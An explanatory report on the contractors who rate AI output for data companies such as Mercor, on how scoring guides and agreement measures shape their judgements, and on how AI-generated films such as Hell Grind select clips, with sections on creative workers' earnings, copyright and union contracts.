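Unlike Krea's annotators and Narreddi, many of the professionals whose judgement AI companies use don't know which model they are training or what is wanted from it. They work on short contracts for data companies, whose job postings usually don't name the AI developer, and they must sign non-disclosure agreements. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists creative writers, improv actors, photo editors, musicians, doctors and air traffic controllers among the people in demand. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and full-time employees with a second job.

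AI companies want film and television workers because software can check whether a program runs but can't easily judge whether an advertisement or a scene is good. According to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), developers have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write down what good work looks like. One supplier of these professionals is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. It was valued at $10 billion in 2025 and says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers.

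### Twenty contracts in eight months

The screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote about rating AI output for pay in *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), which Wired and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project published in May. Fowler took 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months and calls such work "the new waiting tables". Moneywise's *‘The train has left the station’* reports that Fowler started after film and television work had failed to recover fully from the 2023 strikes and a producer had then failed to pay Fowler a six-figure sum.

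An AI system conducted the interviews, and recent graduates managed the projects. In a passage from the essay quoted by Longreads (2026), Fowler types rubrics, or scoring guides, into an online table and waits in a queue on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, Fowler was hired for, and dismissed from, seven projects on four platforms. Each time, the work page, chat channel and shared documents disappeared without a message.

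Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies said much the same. This doesn't really contradict Fowler, because a company may be unable to give any notice if a client cancels overnight.

A marketing writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya had a similar experience. After losing work to ChatGPT, Katya answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it had been cancelled. Katya had been counting on the money to pay the first and last month's rent on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after signing. Katya accepted and worked until bedtime.

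### What the hourly rates leave out

Mercor told CBS News that the AI training jobs it recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour. That average is a poor guide to screenwriters' pay because it also covers specialists such as psychiatrists, who can earn up to $350 an hour. General reviewers get $50. The average would be $105 if, for example, 80% of the jobs paid $50 and 20% paid $325.

Gaps between projects affect workers' income as much as the hourly rate does. Someone who works 30 hours a week at $45 an hour earns $1,350 a week, but averages only $675 if they have no work for half the weeks.

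Legal status affects who carries this risk. In the United States, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay, while independent contractors are not. To decide which a worker is, courts look closely at how much control the company has over the work, and the label in the contract doesn't settle the question. Monitoring software and detailed instructions are signs of control, but Fowler was free to work for five platforms, which looks more like running a small business.

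### Which tasks could train an image or video scorer

Most of the work in these accounts involves chatbots. Robin Palmer, who has written television films for the Disney Channel and Hallmark, spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write better fiction. On her second project, Katya judged real chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes another chatbot project, in which people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

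The table compares these tasks with the work of contractors who review image edits for Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

| Task | Who did it | Most likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Write ideal answers and lists of criteria | Katya | Training a chatbot or an automatic judge of its answers |
| Rate conversations for tone and following instructions | Katya | Training or testing a chatbot |
| Criticise structure, characters and transitions in AI-written stories | Palmer | Improving a chatbot's fiction |
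| Choose the better of two edited images | Copilot reviewers | Training an image reward model or testing an image editor |

Only the last task produces preference pairs of images. Notes on dialogue won't train a scorer to detect that an actor's face has changed halfway through a shot. But the method of writing criteria is easy to apply to video. A film editor could write a checklist for generated clips, and a vision-language model could check each clip against it, much as Krea's software checks a picture against the separate requirements in its prompt.

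Few ratings can be traced from the worker to a finished model. The worker often doesn't know the client, the contract forbids discussing the job, and the developer may mix the ratings with millions of others or discard them. Fowler's rubrics may have shaped a chatbot, a judge for another kind of model, or no product.

### The people who compare Copilot's edits

Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reported on internal documents about at least hundreds of contractors who review Copilot's work. Each task shows a user's prompt, the picture the user uploaded and two edited versions. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) sets out the four things they have to check:

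- whether Copilot made the requested change
- whether it left the rest of the picture alone
- whether the edit has visible faults
- how good the picture is overall

If someone asks for a cup on a table, the cup should be the only difference.

The instructions also tell reviewers to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, go with their first impression. This makes some sense, because people often notice that a picture looks wrong before they can say why. But reviewers who judge at a glance may also favour smoother skin or stronger colours, even when the user only asked for a cup. They should catch this in the second check if they look closely enough.

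Such choices could train a reward model directly, although Microsoft may use them only to compare two versions of its editor. One contractor complained of having to decide "what model generated the appropriate bust size", which suggests that the two pictures sometimes come from different models.

That complaint concerned the large number of sexual requests. Users asked Copilot to shorten women's skirts or put people into sexual positions, and one set consisted of eight upskirt photographs. Other reviewers saw pro-anorexia material and a prompt that seemed intended to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. The faces in the uploaded photographs were uncensored. The contractors' job was to judge how well Copilot had carried out a request, not to flag harmful requests.

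This is a problem for the data as well as for the people. A reviewer who thinks neither edit should exist still has to pick one, and training on that choice has the same effect as if the reviewer had liked the chosen edit. The reward model would learn which sexualised edit followed the request better, but not that the reviewer objected to both. A separate safety filter could still block the request, but the reviewer's objection would have to be collected separately to inform that filter.

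Prolific hires at least some of the contractors. In guidelines that a contractor quoted on an internal message board, the company advises particular caution with generative AI because researchers can't fully control what participants see. Prolific didn't answer Cox's request for comment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct. The reply doesn't address what reviewers have to look at.

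### How a scoring guide changes a judgement

Reward models need labels that mean the same thing no matter who supplied them, so data companies give experts a guide and check whether they all apply it the same way. Some information can get lost in this process.

A film editor compares two clips generated from a prompt that describes a man opening a letter and reading it. The scoring guide gives one point each for showing all the requested action, keeping the face stable, moving naturally and having no visible faults. Clip A cuts to the man's daughter just before he reads the letter, so it loses the point for requested action and gets three. Clip B stays on him until he finishes reading and gets four. The editor would use clip A in a film because the cut makes the audience wonder what the letter says, but the recorded winner is clip B.

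The guide is reasonable. The user asked to see the man read, and the checklist stops a hurried reviewer from passing a clip in which his fingers merge with the envelope. But it has no item for suspense. Adding one would help with this clip, but the same cut might be confusing in another film.

A common way to measure agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

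Suppose two reviewers each accept 160 of 200 clips and reach the same verdict on 170 of them, or 85%. If each had accepted 80% of the clips at random, they would have agreed on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

A manager can raise kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, by removing careless reviewers, removing a thoughtful reviewer who keeps disagreeing, or simplifying the guide until nobody needs any knowledge of film to apply it. A higher kappa doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

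Data companies can also compare a worker's answers with approved ones. Fowler mentions a "Golden Task", which in annotation work usually means an example with an approved answer. HPSv3's entry test worked in a similar way and tended to exclude people whose taste differed from that of its 20 artists. When the next contract depends on matching the approved answers, even an expert who passes such a test has a reason to enter a guess at what the guide's author would say instead of their own judgment.

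Screenwriters normally get a credit for a script but not for a rubric, and a non-disclosure agreement can make it hard to show the work to a future employer. Experts who judge a scene without the rest of the script, or without knowing what the client wants it for, also lack much of the information an editor would ask for first.

People who write the guides gain an unusual kind of influence. If a developer uses a prompt in 50 rounds of training and the model makes 24 outputs each time, one set of criteria affects 1,200 rewards. The writer could have reviewed far fewer outputs by hand, but a small mistake in the wording also affects all 1,200 rewards.

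### Paid work or training a replacement

Some people like the job. Palmer compares it to helping a student improve, and would rather have good writers train AI than bad ones. Katya enjoyed working with the models and said it felt like having a real job, until the project disappeared. *Rent Versus Obsolescence*, a blog post by rawveg that draws on a *Hollywood Reporter* investigation, describes Steven Woolworth, a former development executive who found work through Mercor after a year and a half without a job. Gabe Sena, a film editor, took the work partly to avoid becoming "a dinosaur in my field".

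Others find the work miserable. Fowler calls the contracts "soul-crushing", and a veteran writer asked how often anyone could tell a machine it was wrong without losing their mind. Palmer acknowledges that some colleagues might compare the work to crossing a picket line. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) reports the same conflict among journalists. One who had worked for Meta described people like themselves as the fuel in AI's car.

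These accounts are too few to show what most raters think, and most of 凤凰网's sources asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The workers also give different reasons for needing the money. Katya blames ChatGPT for the loss of a marketing career, while Fowler's troubles began with a slow recovery from the strikes and an unpaid fee. Fowler's essay is good evidence of what the contracts are like, but it doesn't show that AI had already replaced screenwriters.

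The Writers Guild's AI rules cover a different kind of work. According to Written By, the Guild's magazine, the 2023 contract bars studios from forcing writers to use generative AI or paying them a lower rewrite fee because a draft was machine-generated. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated. None of these rules sets pay or notice for someone who scores a chatbot's scene for a data company. The Guild also says that AI companies built their models on the mass theft of writers' work, which explains why some members would see this job as a betrayal, but the objection doesn't bar them from taking it.

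One screenwriter refusing the work has very little effect, because Mercor alone has 30,000 people working each week. If most experienced screenwriters refused together, AI companies would have to offer better terms or use less experienced raters. This would be hard to organise, because workers don't know which client they are all working for and their chat channel can disappear overnight.

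## AI-made films and commercial work: who chooses what is used

Filmmakers who use generators also spend their days judging AI output, but for their own film, with the script and the neighbouring shots at hand. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy from 2026 about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld, is one of the better documented cases. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company, made it to promote its platform, which offers video generators from several developers. Screen Daily reports that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, produced the film in about two weeks for under $500,000.

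Most of the figures come from Higgsfield, which wants the process to look fast and cheap. The company says a comparable conventional film would cost around $50 million. In Higgsfield's own production diary, the director Chuck Russell estimated that similar material would cost $5 million or more, according to Video Highlight's *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, a machine-written summary. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that Higgsfield presented the film at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival, although some headlines said it premiered at the festival itself.

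### From script to final cut

Accounts differ on how the script was written. Higgsfield told Screen Daily that the script was "fundamentally human-driven" and that the filmmakers had developed it over several years, while Video Highlight describes a script finished in three days with a custom AI tool. Both could be true if the writers brought an old story and used AI to draft the script.

The fullest account of the next steps is *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*, a newsletter by pjace, an AI filmmaker who interviewed two of the directors about the first episode of what Higgsfield originally planned as a series. The team made a sheet of pictures for each character, with front, back and close-up views, various moods, and props such as a skateboard. For the museum at the centre of the story, they generated one master picture, made five camera angles from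 it and joined them into a collage. They prepared intact and wrecked versions of the building, and a dark one for the climax. The video generator, Seedance 2.0, used these pictures as references, which helped it keep faces and walls consistent between clips.

To plan crowded scenes, the directors built rough 3D models and put coloured shapes where the characters should stand. The language model Claude turned these layouts and the script into prompts. Creative Bloq reports that the prompts were often about 3,000 words long and specified the lens and the lighting, with instructions such as "no floating props".

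Each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage. To get another take, the directors changed the prompt and generated the footage again. They wrote pauses into the dialogue because crowded lines made the characters move too fast. They also repeated a short description of each character's voice in every prompt.

The directors then edited their own scenes and sent them to a lead editor, who assembled the film. In the final colour work, the team matched the shots to each other and added grain and glow to soften the digital look.

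### How many clips it takes

The first 25 minutes contain 253 shots and took 16,181 generated clips, or about 64 per shot. At 15 seconds each, the clips would run for about 67 hours. The average shot lasts six seconds, so the editors usually kept less than half of a clip they used.

pjace gives a much kinder ratio, with directors picking the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations. The two figures may describe different stages, since the lead editor could drop many of the cuts that directors had picked. Difficult scenes also push up the average. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that shots with several characters can feel like "a slot machine" and may need hundreds of attempts before everyone stands and moves in the right place.

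KOCPC, a technology blog, lists wrong eye contact, stiff faces and continuity errors among the reasons for rejecting clips. It puts the cost of this part of the film at up to $69,000, or roughly $4 per clip and $270 per shot. If that is right, computing cost about $2,800 per finished minute for this part and, based on the reported total of $400,000, about $4,700 per minute for the rest. The team doesn't seem to have needed less computing with practice, although it may have switched to more expensive settings.

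Video Highlight reports that each team aimed for 2.5 minutes of usable footage a day. At the ratio for the opening, that means generating about 1,600 clips, and watching each one once would take almost seven hours. People working at that pace have to reject most clips after a second or two.

Smaller productions also generate far more than they use. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that Kévin Mendiboure made the short *Catacombs* by himself in 242 hours. In *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (Seitz, 2026), the actor and director David Bianchi describes a clip of 3 minutes 38 seconds that took 1,200 renders, about $2,500 in credits and over 200 hours of work by a team of four. Even at $25 an hour, the labour would cost twice as much as the credits.

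Short advertisements need much less selection. OpenAI says users of Higgsfield's Click-to-Ad tool, which uses OpenAI's models, now tend to get a usable video in one or two attempts, where they used to need five or six prompts. But Higgsfield is OpenAI's customer, and a single social media post doesn't have to meet as high a standard as a shot that has to match 252 others.

### Which choices a score could make

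An automatic score could narrow the clips before an editor makes the final choice, a form of best-of-N selection. Suppose one clip in 64 is right for a shot, and a scorer passes 80% of the right clips and 20% of the wrong ones. That is close to the accuracy VideoReward's motion score reached on portrait clips. The editor would then watch about 13 clips instead of 64, but would miss the right one a fifth of the time. At $4 a clip, generating more may be cheaper than having the editor watch them all.

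The later choices are harder to automate because the usual scorers receive only one clip and its prompt. Malik Zenger, who directed the Viking film *Mork* for Higgsfield, put each new shot into the edit to check its lighting and continuity before generating the next one. Zenger used a screenshot from a wide shot of a wrecked room as the reference for the close-ups, so that the overturned tables stayed where they had fallen. A scorer that doesn't receive the previous shot could give the highest score to a close-up in which the table is upright again.

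That gap looks fixable, because RewardDance already compares a new output with a reference, and a developer could train a similar model on pairs of adjacent shots. Plot is a bigger problem. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* reports that critics called the film's plot nonsensical while some viewers admired its visuals, and choosing the best-looking clip every time would not fix such a plot. In advertising, the scorer often lacks information that the client has. A brand may reject a beautiful clip because the bottle has last year's label, and a scorer can detect this only if someone has given it information about the new label.

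Filmmakers' choices could also become training data. The 253 chosen shots and thousands of rejected clips resemble preference pairs, and Higgsfield tracks whether users download, publish or share the advertisements they make. Sacra's *Higgsfield Orchestrates AI Video Models* quotes an interview in which Mashrabov says Higgsfield helps almost all providers of closed models with post-training. It's unclear whether that work uses data on users' choices. Such choices would be imperfect labels of quality, because an editor may reject an excellent clip when the scene already has enough close-ups.

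### What a festival juror noticed

*What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises an article by Brian Welk, an IndieWire critic who watched six hours of AI shorts as a juror for the Reply AI Film Festival in Venice. Welk found that certain visual styles recurred in unrelated films, many entries were dreamlike or surreal, and the storytelling often lagged behind the technical novelty. He thought the better films used the tools to express a specific idea.

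Other critics' reactions varied widely. In *I went to an AI film festival at Hot Docs*, Sloan describes 16 shorts in Toronto as ranging from "cloying monstrosity" to "surprising competence". In *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible*, Thorbecke (2026) describes expecting slop at another festival and being surprised by how much humanity came through.

Preference training could plausibly cause some of the sameness that Welk saw, since training FLUX on HPSv2.1 sharply reduced its range of styles. But it explains the surrealism poorly, because general preference scores tend to be higher for clean, conventional pictures. gen-ai.news suggests that dreamlike films may work around the generators' weaknesses. If a staircase changes shape between two shots, viewers of a dream sequence may think it was intended.

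The tools also have their own styles. Higgsfield's content lead, Adil Alimzhanov, told TheWrap that the company tries to build in a naturalistic look, so that even the prompt "girl standing in a park" produces film grain, skin texture and a deliberate camera angle. This avoids the AI look, but thousands of users may get the same grain. Filmmakers also copy each other. Zenger's prompt for a feast scene names a Kodak film stock and the directors Robert Eggers and Andrei Tarkovsky, and Higgsfield now publishes the prompts for *Hell Grind* as teaching material.

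Training data is another possible source, since Krea found strong saturation in versions of its generator that had no preference training. Festival entries can't be used to separate these causes. That would require running the same prompts through one video generator before and after preference training, with the platform's built-in look on and off, and comparing the variety of the results.

### Who earns more

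The stock-media company Envato surveyed 1,033 creatives in 103 countries and territories about AI. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports these results:

- 87% use AI at work at least occasionally.
- 58% use it every day, up from 49% a year earlier.
- 8% actively avoid it, up from 3%.
- More than half of the AI users have used it on key client work without telling the client.
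- One in four reports a financial benefit.

Envato sells AI tools and sponsored the article, so the low figure for financial benefit is more believable than the high figures for use. If many respondents are Envato's customers, they probably use such tools more than other creatives. The survey also misses people who have already left the field, and it has no comparison group. A designer whose income fell by 5% might have lost 15% without using AI, or might have earned more if nobody had it.

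Saving time may not bring in extra money. A freelancer paid by the hour bills fewer hours, and clients who hear how quick AI is expect faster work. pjace complains that a major studio asked for an advertisement in "a few days" and blames the trend of boasting about short production times.

Job posts are better evidence of demand than a survey of those still working. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) covers posts on a large freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators became widely available in 2022, posts for image creation fell by 17% compared with posts for work that AI was less able to do. The study counted video services among that work, and it is too old to show the effect of today's video generators. Fewer posts don't always mean less work, because clients can hire people elsewhere.

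All of these figures measure generative AI as a whole and don't isolate the effect of reward models. A client who replaces an illustrator with a generator may not care how its developer trained it, but preference training has probably made generators more attractive to such clients. Nobody has measured how much work this has eliminated or created.

### Is taste the scarce skill?

Many people in the business think choosing well will be the skill that keeps its value. "You can't replace taste," Bianchi said at TheWrap's conference, and Mediaweek drew the same lesson from an Australian festival that cut 67 hours of entries to four winners. The economic argument is that when anyone can generate 64 versions of a shot for $270, making versions is no longer the bottleneck, so the person who can pick the right one becomes more valuable.

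*Hell Grind* is an awkward example for this argument. About $400,000 of its $500,000 budget went to computing. If the 15 people who did the choosing had received all the rest, they would have averaged less than $7,000 each. A skill can be essential to a film without being well paid, particularly if many people have it or if one person with AI can do the choosing for a production that used to employ dozens.

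Taste is also hard to sell if nobody can define it. In the essay *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026), an artist who works with code, says taste is acquired through years of making things and is often impossible to put into words. Moussa finds little comfort in the idea that such a fleeting feeling is the last thing separating artists from machines, and thinks the AI industry uses the word largely as marketing. The essay draws on Celine Nguyen's *Why We Like Things*, which traces the idea of taste as an economic advantage back to earlier waves of automation.

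Companies are trying to put some of this judgement into software. *Should your enterprise build a custom AI harness?* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the publisher Inkitt employs about 15 video producers who meet daily to discuss what worked the day before and how to build it into the company's film-making system. Reward models do something similar with the preferences of large groups. Both are likely to be better at common judgements, such as which face looks stiff, than at recognising that an ugly shot is right for a particular scene. So human taste will probably keep some value, mostly where a project departs from what people usually like, but such projects may not provide enough work for everyone who now makes a living from more ordinary jobs.

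If editors learn to choose by cutting hundreds of routine scenes, and software takes over that work, fewer beginners will get the practice. Higgsfield's free online academy offers one substitute by showing students many images and clips and asking them to find what is wrong. This may teach them to spot faults such as plastic-looking skin, but finding faults is only part of knowing what a film needs.

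### Copyright in what people choose

Indie Shorts Mag's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Film?* (2026) describes the basic US rule, under which a film made with AI gets copyright only if a person contributed enough creative control, selection or modification. Purely machine-made output is in the public domain.

Copyright can cover the way someone selects and arranges material that has no protection itself. In 2023, the US Copyright Office registered the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the author's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but refused to register the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. In a 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It also concluded that deciding to keep an output doesn't make someone its author.

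Choosing one clip from 64 therefore probably wouldn't give *Hell Grind*'s makers a copyright in that clip, however long they spent looking. They would have a stronger claim to the order and timing of the 253 shots, and to the parts of the script that people wrote. Copying a whole edited scene could infringe their copyright, though reusing a single unaltered clip might not. The 3D layouts and edited references make this less certain, because a person's own drawing or model can remain recognisable in the output. If a production used scores to choose and order its clips, it would have less human selection to protect.

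### What the union contracts require

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has a new contract with the major studios that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.4% of the votes, on a turnout of 19.3%. The contract restricts synthetic performers, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as characters made entirely with generative AI that don't replicate a specific performer. Producers may use one only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union expects this condition and arbitration to limit such performers to a handful of unusual cases, though much will depend on what arbitrators accept as value.

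The Writers Guild's new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and the guild's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* confirms that the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023, including the ban on forcing writers to use generative AI.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a technology company that hasn't signed can work with a team in Almaty and cast a whole film with synthetic performers. The contracts cover acting and writing, but much of the choosing in an AI-made film happens during editing. Hollywood's film editors bargain separately, through the union IATSE.
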